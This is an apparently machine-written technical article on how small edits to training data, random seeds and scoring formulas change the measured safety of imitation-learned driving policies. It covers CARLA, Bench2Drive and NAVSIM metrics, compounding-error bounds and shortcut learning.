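# How training data changes the measured safety of learned driving agents

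## What learned driving agents are trained on and how their safety is scored

A learned driving agent is a program that drives a vehicle using what it learned in training, with few or no hand-written driving rules. Its core is the policy, the function that turns what the vehicle observes (camera images, its own speed, a navigation instruction) into a planned path or a control command. Many policies come from imitation learning, in which training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded driving of an expert, either a human or another program. Developers retrain the policy whenever they add recordings, correct labels or remove a faulty batch.

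If a team retrains a policy on almost the same data and its collision rate in testing rises, the increase could have several causes. The few changed recordings may have mattered, and the policy may have lost a skill. The policy may have lost nothing, and the rate may have risen because training and testing both involve chance. Or the driving may have changed a little in a way that the scoring formula magnifies. Risk metrics that engineers compute with a learned planner are open to the same ambiguity. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what goes into training and exactly what the score counts.

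### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recorded situations and actions. Write $o$ for what the policy observes, $a$ for what the expert did, $D$ for the recordings and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\,\big]$$

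where $\ell$ is some measure of the distance between the policy's action and the expert's.

*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used recordings of a handcrafted autopilot driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator whose internal state the autopilot could read. Each frame contains the car's position, orientation and speed, an image from a forward-facing camera, a navigation command (follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight) and a bird's-eye map of the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The training target is a short series of waypoints, which need no manual labeling because they are the places where the autopilot's car went next. The full set contains 100 trajectories recorded at ten frames per second, or about 157,000 frames and four hours of driving.

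The loss is an average over frames. If another car cuts in for three seconds, the event fills 30 of those 157,000 frames, about 0.02%. A policy that handles it badly can still reach a low loss, and deleting the event before retraining hardly changes the average, even if it was the only cut-in in the data. Chen and colleagues partly compensated for this by sampling high-loss frames more often.

Distance from the expert's path is also a poor measure of danger. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an overtaking manoeuvre in which a small deviation from the human's path causes a collision but adds little to the loss. In its other example, the human brakes hard, so a plan that runs ahead of the human's path may hit the car in front, while one that lags behind is usually safe. A symmetric loss such as squared error is the same for both plans if they are equally far from the human's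 path.

### The two stages of Learning by Cheating

A policy that drives from camera images has to learn to see and to act at the same time. Chen and colleagues separated the two jobs. In the first stage they trained a privileged agent, meaning an agent that receives exact positions and maps from the simulator, which a real vehicle would have to infer from its sensors. It took the map $M$, the speed $v$ and the command $c$, and learned by behaviour cloning to predict the autopilot's waypoints $w$ by minimising

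$$\mathbb{E}_{(M,v,c,w)}\big[\,\lVert w - f^*(M,v)^c \rVert_1\,\big],$$

the sum of the absolute errors in the waypoints. During training they also rotated each map by up to five degrees and shifted it by up to about a metre, and moved the waypoints to match. The agent therefore practised getting back into its lane from positions that the autopilot, which drove without noise, had not recorded.

The second stage trained a student policy that sees only the camera image, the speed and the command. The student imitated the privileged agent instead of the autopilot, again with an absolute-error loss. It trained first on the original recordings. Then it drove in the simulator, and the privileged agent supplied the waypoints it would have chosen in every state the student reached. This procedure is called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The recordings could not provide these waypoints because they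 covered only states the autopilot had visited. The privileged agent could also supply waypoints for all four commands at once, so the student could learn from a single frame what to do for each command.

When someone edits the demonstrations and retrains such a system, the privileged agent changes. Its waypoints are the student's labels, so the student changes too, and then visits different states and collects different data.

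"Learning by Cheating" reported the first 100% success rate on all tasks of the original CARLA benchmark. A trial on that benchmark succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the route would take at 10 km/h, even if it collided with something or ran a red light, so the 100% rate does not show that the agent drove safely. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and analysed infractions separately. They also tested on NoCrash, a benchmark on which a collision above a set threshold fails the trial.

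### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning the policy has no expert action to match. It acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and training raises the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The designer can put a collision penalty straight into the reward, which behaviour cloning has no place for. And because the policy generates its own training data by driving, "almost the same data" has to mean something else: almost the same scenarios, simulated traffic and reward.

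Many systems combine the two methods. Shang and colleagues mention BC-SAC, which starts from an imitation policy and then fine-tunes it in a simulation built from real driving data. Their own DriveDPO trains first on a blend of similarity to the human path and a rule-based safety score, then on pairs of one good path and one unsafe path. In some pairs, the unsafe path lies close to the human's. DriveDPO reached a PDM score (explained below) of 90.0, 1.9 points above the best pure imitation method in their comparison. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the safety score used in training was also the PDM score.

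### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation compares the policy's planned path with the recorded one, and the plan does not affect what happens next. This method takes few resources and is repeatable. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy drive in a simulator, where its actions determine what it sees next. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) calls closed-loop evaluation the more faithful measure of driving quality, because every scene a driver meets depends on what the driver did before, including any errors. Only a closed-loop test exposes a policy to covariate shift, the difference between the situations in its training data and those its own driving creates.

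Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the open-loop distance error of seven published policies with their closed-loop driving score. With so few policies, the rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) is no evidence of a relationship.

Four test environments come up again and again in this field:

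- CARLA renders camera images and other sensor data for artificial towns and roads, and recomputes the scene at every step in response to the policy. Its public Leaderboard consists of predefined routes with staged situations such as merges, roundabouts and emergency vehicles, in varied weather and light.
- Bench2Drive, from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, has 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult event from a list of 44 scenario types. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe it as the default closed-loop benchmark for policies that drive from sensor data.
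- nuPlan combines a large collection of real driving recordings with a closed-loop simulator, in which planners receive exact positions and maps but no camera images. A standard run lasts 15 seconds with ten planning steps per second, while other vehicles replay their recorded movements or follow a simple car-following rule.
- *NAVSIM* (2024) uses real sensor data from OpenScene, a reduced version of the nuPlan recordings, and calls the policy once per scene. It then simulates four seconds in which the car follows that plan and all other traffic replays its recorded movements.

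NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. It simulates the consequences of a plan but doesn't feed them back to the policy. Wang and colleagues classify it as open-loop.

### Driving score and success rate

The driving score is the main score of the CARLA Leaderboard. For $n$ routes it is

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,P_i$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed and $P_i$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. How infractions enter $P_i$ depends on the version. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* each infraction multiplies the score by a factor $p_j$. The current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, add up coefficients $c_j$ instead. With $k_{ij}$ for the number of infractions of type $j$ on route $i$:

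$$P_i^{(2.0)} = \prod_j p_j^{\,k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad P_i^{(2.1)} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\,k_{ij}}$$

| Infraction | Factor $p$ (2.0) | Coefficient $c$ (2.1) | Effect of a single infraction under 2.1, $1/(1+c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.588 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
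| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.714 |
| Stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.800 |

Both versions also have a graded penalty for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic.

A car that completes 90% of its route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 90 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 37.8 under the 2.0 rules, whose factors Bench2Drive still uses. Under 2.1 it scores 90 / (1 + 0.40 + 0.70) = 42.9. The two versions give nearly the same score for a single infraction, as the last column of the table shows, but the difference grows as infractions accumulate.

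CARLA made the change in March 2025 because participants had worked out that they could score higher by ending a run early, and it advises against comparing scores across the two versions. Under 2.0, retraining can lower a policy's score even if its collisions per kilometre stay the same. A policy that hits one vehicle in every quarter of a route and gets stuck halfway scores 50 × 0.6² = 18.0. If retraining cures only the stalling, the car finishes the route with four collisions and scores 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13.0, a drop of more than a quarter. Under 2.1 the same change would raise the score from 20.8 to 26.3. The Leaderboard also lists infractions per kilometre, which is the first figure to check when a driving score changes.

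The success rate, Bench2Drive's other main number, is stricter and coarser:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\text{routes completed without any infraction}}{\text{all routes}}$$

The car in the 90% example simply fails. On 220 routes, each route that flips from success to failure costs 0.45 percentage points.

The driving score and success rate both depend on more than the policy's weights. Bench2Drive removes the slow-driving penalty from the driving score, reports speed separately as "efficiency" and allows more time per route. Wang and colleagues cite the policy Hydra-NeXt, which scores 65.89 with CARLA's own handling of slow driving and 73.86 with Bench2Drive's. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one model's success rate fell from 49.09% to 40.45%, without retraining, when the rule for choosing its target speed changed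 from the median speed to the fastest one that counted as safe.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller, which converts planned waypoints into steering, sometimes discards the policy's steering and aims at the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. They switched this off and reran two widely cited policies on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and it completed no route successfully, while VAD's score went from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy policy that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.57. Ten routes is a small sample, and a difference of a few points may mean nothing, but UniAD's drop is too large to dismiss. With a controller like this, retraining could damage a policy's steering and the score might barely change.

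### The PDM score

NAVSIM's main score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner for nuPlan. For one scene it is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 after a collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and otherwise 1. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP (ego progress) is the car's progress as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a threshold. C (comfort) measures whether acceleration and jerk stay within comfort limits.

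A plan with 80% progress and no other fault scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. If it comes too close to another car, the time-to-collision (TTC) term falls to 0 and the score is 0.50. If it hits that car, the score is 0. Shifting the planned path by half a metre can therefore leave the score unchanged or reduce it to 0, depending on what is nearby.

The benchmark averages these scores over scenes. As *S2Planner* (2026) points out, applying the formula to average subscores does not give the correct average score. For TransFuser, a standard baseline policy, NAVSIM's average subscores give 80.1, but the actual PDM score is 84.0 because failures tend to occur in the same scenes. Comparing a policy before and after retraining therefore requires the scores for each scene.

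The PDM score misses some failures. It doesn't check for traffic lights or stop signs, so a policy that stopped obeying red lights could keep the same score. It also excludes collisions considered someone else's fault, such as certain rear-end impacts. NAVSIM's second version adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and waives a violation if the human driver also committed it. It also tests the policy on synthetic follow-up scenes and gives more weight to those near the point where the first plan ended, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes.

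The PDM score predicts closed-loop driving much better than distance error does. *NAVSIM* compared 151 rule-based and learned planners in the nuPlan simulator, and the PDM score tracked their closed-loop results more closely than nuPlan's distance-based open-loop score did. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDM score and Bench2Drive driving score, though across only eight policies. One of the eight, SafeDrive, came third on the PDM score and fifth on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower driving-score rank to penalties for slow driving, but the Bench2Drive protocol they used excludes those penalties from the driving score.

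The PDM scores of those eight policies differ by as much as ten points. Retraining a policy usually changes its PDM score by far less, and when PDM scores are that close, they are only loosely related to driving scores. For example, WoTE and Hydra-NeXt, two of the eight, differ by 0.3 points in PDM score but by 12 points in driving score.

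## Why a small change in the data can become a large change in the score

If a team deletes a few hundred frames from a training set of a million and retrains the policy, the average loss may hardly change while the collision rate in testing rises by eight percentage points. Several things can cause this besides a bug or bad luck. The situation in the deleted frames may be far more common in the test than in the training data. The policy's small mistakes may lead the car into situations the expert never encountered. The retrained policy may rely on a different cue that fits the recordings just as well. The scoring formula may also exaggerate a modest change in driving, though it can hide a serious one too.

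### Rare situations

Say that 500 of 1,000,000 training frames show another car cutting in. At ten frames per second and three seconds per event, that makes about 17 cut-ins, few enough for one faulty batch to contain most of them. After retraining, the policy's average error on such frames rises from 0.1 to 1.0, while its error on everything else stays at 0.1. The average loss rises by

$$0.0005 \times (1.0 - 0.1) = 0.00045,$$

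less than half a percent of its previous value. Anyone watching the loss curve would take that for noise.

Closed-loop tests deliberately include difficult events. If 20% of the test drives include a cut-in, and the policy's collision rate in those drives rises from 10% to 50%, the overall collision rate rises by 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8 points. The jump from 10% to 50% is an assumption, because the loss doesn't determine how many collisions a given error produces.

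Cut-ins are 400 times as common in this test as in the training data, and that ratio does most of the work. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, give the general form. Let $\ell(s)$ be a fixed policy's error in situation $s$, and let $w(s)$ be the frequency of $s$ in the test divided by its frequency in the training data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{train}}(w, \ell).$$

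In the example, the error is 0.1 everywhere before retraining, so the covariance is 0. After retraining, the average error is 0.28 on the test mix and 0.10045 on the training mix, so the covariance is about 0.18. The covariance can be negative if a policy has got worse only in situations that are rare in the test. The formula works only if every test situation occurs at least occasionally in the training data. If an edit removes the last cut-in, the training loss no longer depends on how the policy handles cut-ins.

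Validation losses on two different datasets are also hard to compare because the loss depends partly on how predictable the expert's actions are. Wang and Yang constructed a small numerical example that kept the policy fixed and changed only the mix of situations. The gap between the policy's action probabilities and the expert's grew by 0.042 nats (a unit of information), yet the usual log loss fell by 0.065 because the expert's actions were easier to predict in the new mix. A team that refreshes its validation set along with its training set could see the loss improve while the imitation gets worse.

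Adding data can do harm in the same way as deleting it. Another million frames of uneventful driving would halve the share of cut-ins, and so halve the weight of cut-in errors in the average. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that real driving consists mostly of a few simple behaviours, with a long tail of reactions to rare events, so a policy can get worse as recordings accumulate if their variety grows too slowly. In CARLA, they observed diminishing returns from more demonstrations and some loss of performance in unfamiliar environments. Du, Acerbo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, describe a similar plateau and note that published work often omits critical scenarios from validation. When validation omits them, nobody would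 notice before deployment that a policy had lost the ability to handle them.

### Feedback and the T²ε bound

In closed-loop driving, how often each situation occurs depends on the policy as well as the test. If the car drifts 30 centimetres to the left, the camera shows the lane from a position that is rare in the recordings. The next steering command is likely to be a little worse, and the car drifts further. This is how covariate shift arises, and it can cause a tiny error rate to lower the score substantially.

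Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Consider a drive of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the $T$ decisions and measured in states that the expert visits. A short argument gives the bound:

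1. Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same states as the expert would. The chance that the first mistake comes at decision $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error probability at that decision.
2. The chance of any mistake during the drive is at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t = T\varepsilon$.
3. After the mistake the car may be in states the expert never visited, where $\varepsilon$ guarantees nothing. At worst every remaining decision costs 1, which adds at most $T$.

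Multiplying the probability by the cost gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^*$ the expert.

A 20-second drive at ten decisions per second has $T = 200$. If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the drive is at most 2%, and the extra cost is at most 0.02 × 200 = 4. If each mistake affected only the decision in which it happened, the extra cost would be at most 0.02, so feedback can multiply the cost by 200, the number of decisions. Treating the rise of 0.00045 in the cut-in example as an error rate gives a maximum extra cost of 18 out of a possible 200.

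The figure of 4 is a worst case, reached only if the policy makes all its mistakes at the first decision and never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a less extreme calculation, in which mistakes are equally likely at every decision. The first mistake then comes at decision $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and adds $T-t+1$ to the total. Multiplying each probability by the amount added and summing over all decisions gives about 2.0 for the same numbers, and this sum still grows with the square of $T$.

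A car that drifts slightly in its lane can usually recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the ability to recover limits the harm from errors. Suppose one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards. Then the policy's extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. With $u = 5$, this bound is 0.1 instead of 4. Drifting in an empty lane has a small $u$, but pulling out in front of a lorry has a large one, so the same error rate can be harmless on one road and dangerous on another.

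*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the imitator's shortfall in total reward relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to $T$, rather than $T^2$, and not at all if the total reward for a drive has a fixed ceiling. The result assumes training with log loss, an expert who doesn't act at random, the same weights at every step, and a type of policy that can reproduce the expert exactly. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitation worse. These assumptions fit driving poorly. Two people may respond differently to the same gap in traffic, and for experts who act randomly the squared term returns in general, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. A camera policy also can't reproduce an expert who used information the camera doesn't show.

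Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for continuous actions such as steering angles, where a policy can match the expert closely but almost never exactly. They constructed problems in which the extra error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances die out by themselves and both expert and imitator are smooth and deterministic. The construction uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. Each expert's behaviour keeps its own system stable but destabilises the other, so a learner that imitates well will sometimes amplify its own errors. In their simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

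Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to limit these errors, one of which concerns the data. Ordinary behaviour cloning keeps the errors small if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough and the expert corrects deviations. Data cleaning could therefore do harm if it removes recordings in which the driver wanders a little and steers back. These look like poor demonstrations, but they may be the examples that keep errors from growing.

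Action chunking, which means executing several predicted actions in a row, also helped in the simulation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested it on 90 simulated robot-arm tasks in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* Policies that chose one action at a time from an older observation did as well as chunking. They attributed this partly to smaller compounding errors and partly to delays in the human demonstrators' behaviour. The size of the feedback effect therefore depends on the policy's design as well as its error rate, and two policies with equal loss may respond very differently to the same edit.

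The clearest experimental demonstration comes from simulated walking robots. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned an expert walker using 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and a network large enough to represent the expert. They took a good policy, moved its weights by small amounts in two directions and ran it 20 times at each point. The cloning loss changed smoothly, almost in a straight line, while the reward jumped between neighbouring points. Large swings in reward persisted during training even when every update used fresh demonstrations. Any edit to the data also moves the weights, so a retrained walker could do much better or worse for reasons unrelated to the content of the edit. Driving scores may well be less jagged, because a car that drifts often has time to correct, while a walker that stumbles tends to fall.

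### Shortcuts

A policy can match the expert on nearly every recorded frame and still respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on will agree with the recordings almost everywhere, but on the road it never brakes, because the light stays off until it does. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to rely on the road and drives well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

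A toy version makes it easy to see how few frames decide the matter. Let $h$ be 1 when there is a hazard ahead and $l$ be 1 when the brake light is on, and let the policy brake with strength

$$b = \alpha h + \beta l.$$

During a three-second braking event, $h$ and $l$ are equal in all but about two of the roughly 30 frames. The exceptions are one frame at the start, when the hazard is present but the light is still off, and one just after the end. If a cleaning script drops those transition frames, perhaps because images and controls look misaligned there, every policy with $\alpha + \beta = 1$ fits the remaining data perfectly. When a new hazard appears and the light is off, the policy brakes with strength $\alpha$, which could be 1 or 0 because the training loss is the same for both.

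Giving a policy information about the past can cause the same failure. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a 2019 driving study by Wang et al. (a different group from the one that compared open-loop and closed-loop scores). The study compared two policies that drove in the game Grand Theft Auto V and used the same network, but one also received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
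|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy that predicted the expert better had almost twice as many collisions. The ranges overlap widely, so these figures alone are not conclusive, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in controlled tests. For example, when they added a symbol to the Pong screen showing the expert's previous action, the policy's validation loss fell, but it scored lower when it played.

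Such policies often learn to repeat the last action. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a recording of a car that waits at a red light and pulls away on green. A policy that copies the previous action gets only one frame of that recording wrong, but if it drove the car, it would wait at the light forever. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem and found it in CARLA even with a policy that received only one image and the current speed. Because stationary cars in the recordings nearly always stay stationary in the next frame, the policy learned to treat low speed as a cue not to accelerate.

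Wen and colleagues also derived a rough condition for when copying takes over. Let $\varepsilon_{CP}$ be the share of frames in which the expert's action changes and copying fails, with an error of 1 in each. The loss of the copying policy is then $\varepsilon_{CP}$. The policy that actually drives best has some loss of its own, $e^*$, because images are hard to interpret and demonstrations are noisy. If

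$$e^* > \varepsilon_{CP},$$

copying has the lower loss, and training moves towards it.

A small change in the data can reverse which policy has the lower loss. Suppose $e^* = 0.003$ and the expert's action changes in 4 of every 1,000 frames. Copying then has a loss of 0.004, so the good policy has the lower loss. If a filter for harsh braking and acceleration removes half of those changes while $e^*$ stays about the same, the loss from copying falls to 0.002, and copying has the lower loss after the removal of only 0.2% of the frames. Wen and colleagues admit that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some other policy might both drive better and fit better, and real training doesn't always find the lowest loss. But the argument does explain why deleting a few frames can change how a policy behaves at every traffic light.

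The toy policy with $\alpha + \beta = 1$ is an example of a more general problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models can behave very differently on new kinds of cases. They changed details like the training seed, which left ordinary test performance the same, and then stress-tested the models with inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. The stress-test results varied from model to model in all the areas they studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

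They did not study driving, but the mechanism carries over to any policy whose recordings are consistent with several explanations, and it affects how to interpret a failure after retraining. If the recordings favour the wrong cue, as in Wen's inequality, most retrained copies should share the defect. If the recordings are neutral between two cues, only some copies will have it, and a small data edit may have changed only which cue the retrained policy learned.

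### Scoring

Suppose that a policy finishes all 220 Bench2Drive routes and hits one vehicle on 11 of them. After retraining it has 22 collisions, each with the usual penalty factor of 0.60. How far the averages move depends on where the new collisions fall:

| | Before | 11 new collisions on clean routes | 11 new collisions on the routes that already had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 11 | 22 | 22 |
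| Mean driving score | 98.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| Success rate | 95% | 90% | 95% |

If the new collisions happen on clean routes, collisions double while the driving score drops 2 points and the success rate drops 5 points. If they happen on routes that had already failed, the success rate doesn't change. A reader who saw only the driving score might call either result a minor regression.

The averages can change little even when a policy loses a whole skill. Bench2Drive has only five routes per scenario type on average. A policy that used to handle one type perfectly and now hits one vehicle on each of that type's five routes loses 0.9 points of driving score and 2.3 points of success rate. A collision also lowers a stronger policy's score by more. It removes 40 points on a route the car would otherwise have finished cleanly, but only 20 on one where the car gets stuck halfway.

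The same driving would score quite differently under other rules. On the original CARLA benchmark, where reaching the goal counted as success, the success rate would have stayed at 100%. NoCrash, which Codevilla and colleagues introduced, has 25 episodes for each combination of town, weather and traffic level, so one more crash lowers the success rate for that combination by 4 percentage points. The first crash ends the episode, so a second can't count.

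### Finding out which cause is at work

The scoring formula is the easiest possible cause to check, because it needs no new driving. The team can apply one formula to the logs from both policies and compare the raw counts of collisions and red-light violations, per route and per kilometre. If the driving score has changed but the counts have not, the cause is the formula or how far the car got along the route. Higher counts mean that the driving itself has changed.

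To look for a lost rare skill, the team has to break down the results by situation, such as cut-ins, junctions and pedestrians. For each situation, it should measure the policy's error on held-out expert frames and then its collisions in the simulator. If the error jumps on cut-in frames and the new collisions are concentrated in cut-in tests, that is strong evidence that the edited data is the cause. Both policies need the same mix of tests, because otherwise a change in the mix could look like a change in skill.

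If the error on expert frames has not changed for any type of situation and the car still crashes more, the remaining explanations are feedback and shortcuts. Shorter test drives can separate them. The team starts the car where the expert was 20 seconds before the event, then 10 seconds, then 2. A policy that succeeds from 2 seconds away but fails from 20 is probably accumulating errors as it drives. A policy that relies on a shortcut, such as waiting for the brake light, will fail from any starting point. If the expert is a program, the team can also query it for the correct action in the states the policy reached. An error rate far above the one on expert frames confirms that the policy has reached states unlike those in its training data, though a shortcut can also lead it to such states.

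Testing for a shortcut requires changing the suspected cue directly. In what D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive tests, researchers change one feature of the input, keep the rest the same, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For a driving policy, that could mean masking the dashboard, replacing the recent path with a different one, or feeding a false speed to a car waiting at a green light. If the car then pulls away, the true speed reading was keeping it stopped, since the light was already green.

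None of these checks shows that the data edit caused the change in the score. A policy retrained on the old data with another seed might have picked up the same shortcut or failed the same five routes, so the team also needs to know how often that happens without the edit.

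## Measuring how much the score moves when the data stays the same

A team that trains the same policy twice on the same recordings will usually get two different scores. One reason is the training seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, so runs with different seeds produce different networks. Another is the choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), because the score rises and falls during training. The simulator also adds randomness, and in CARLA even a single checkpoint can score differently when it drives the same routes again. Until the team knows how large these effects are, it can't attribute a lower score to an edit to the data.

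Codevilla and colleagues split the variance of a policy's score $S$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_I(S\mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_I[S\mid D]\big)$$

Here $D$ is the training dataset and $I$ is the randomness of training. The first term measures how much scores vary among policies trained on the same data, and the second measures how much the average score varies between datasets. The claim that an edit to the dataset made the policy worse is about average scores, but the difference between one old policy and one new policy reflects both kinds of variation.

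### Early experiments in CARLA

In 2019 Codevilla and colleagues trained their policy CILRS 12 times with different seeds and tested it on NoCrash. They report a variance in success rate of 23% on empty roads, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. When part of the network started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figures fell to 4%, 12% and 38%. The unit is unclear, but if these are variances in squared percentage points, the standard deviations range from 2.0 to 6.5 points. Either way, fixed starting weights reduced the variation a lot on empty roads but very little in dense traffic.

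Two of these policies differed only in the random seed. One pressed the throttle harder and tended to rear-end other cars. The other often stopped when there was no hazard, and ran out of time. If someone had edited the braking data between those two runs, the edit would have seemed an obvious explanation for the difference.

Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020), in *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, trained CILRS with five random seeds on the same set of recordings. In a town the policy had not seen, the best seed succeeded in 34% of drives and the worst in 17%. In dense traffic, the five success rates were 0, 2, 4, 4 and 18%. Another policy, which received a simplified image marking only roads, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, had an average success rate of 58% and a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 6.2 for CILRS. The spread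 therefore depends on the design of the policy as well as the test.

Researchers at the time usually trained a model once and repeated only the test drives, which misses the variation between training runs. Behl and colleagues took the best CILRS model that Codevilla's team had released and tested it three times in the same conditions. The standard deviation of its score was 2 to 4 points, depending on traffic. Across five training runs of their own, the standard deviation was 6 to 9 points.

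The released model also scored far higher than Behl and colleagues' own training runs, with 71, 59 and 31% in the three traffic levels against averages of 41, 30 and 6%. They suspected that the difference came from the training data, which Codevilla's team had not released. Picking the best seed may also have contributed. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 7 points here, which is too little to explain the whole gap. But if the policy in use was the best of five runs and its replacement comes from a single run, the score should fall by about 7 points even with identical data.

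The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the seed. Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, trained the TransFuser policy for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it every five epochs on ten long routes. The driving score moved between about 5 and 35 and never settled. They then compared several rules for choosing a checkpoint. These are some of the resulting test scores:

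| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | 167,000 images, first seed | 167,000 images, second seed | 228,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 26.3 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Lowest validation loss | 16.9 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| Best on 160 very short routes | 32.7 | 13.7 | 26.3 |
| Best on 12 long routes | 26.3 | 28.9 | 30.8 |

The 61,000 extra images seem to do harm with the checkpoint from the last epoch, but to help with the checkpoint that drove best on 12 long validation routes.

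Klingner and colleagues also could not make CARLA 0.9.13 fully deterministic. They drove each selected policy over the test routes three times and got standard deviations of 2.6 to 4.8 points. The expert, a handcrafted program with no training seed, averaged 46.8 with a standard deviation of 7.2. The policy trained on 228,000 images averaged 32.2 and the one trained on 167,000 averaged 28.8. That difference of 3.4 points is about one standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs because each average comes from a single run.

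### Repeated trainings of recent planners

Scores have risen a lot since then and the spreads have shrunk, but seeds still change which situations a policy fails in. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the nuPlan planner Pluto four times, changing only the seed, and the open-loop losses were almost indistinguishable. They then tested the best checkpoint from each run on 1,118 scenes, without Pluto's rule-based fallback. The scores ranged from 89.3 to 90.3 when other traffic replayed its recorded movements, and from 79.3 to 81.6 when it reacted to the car.

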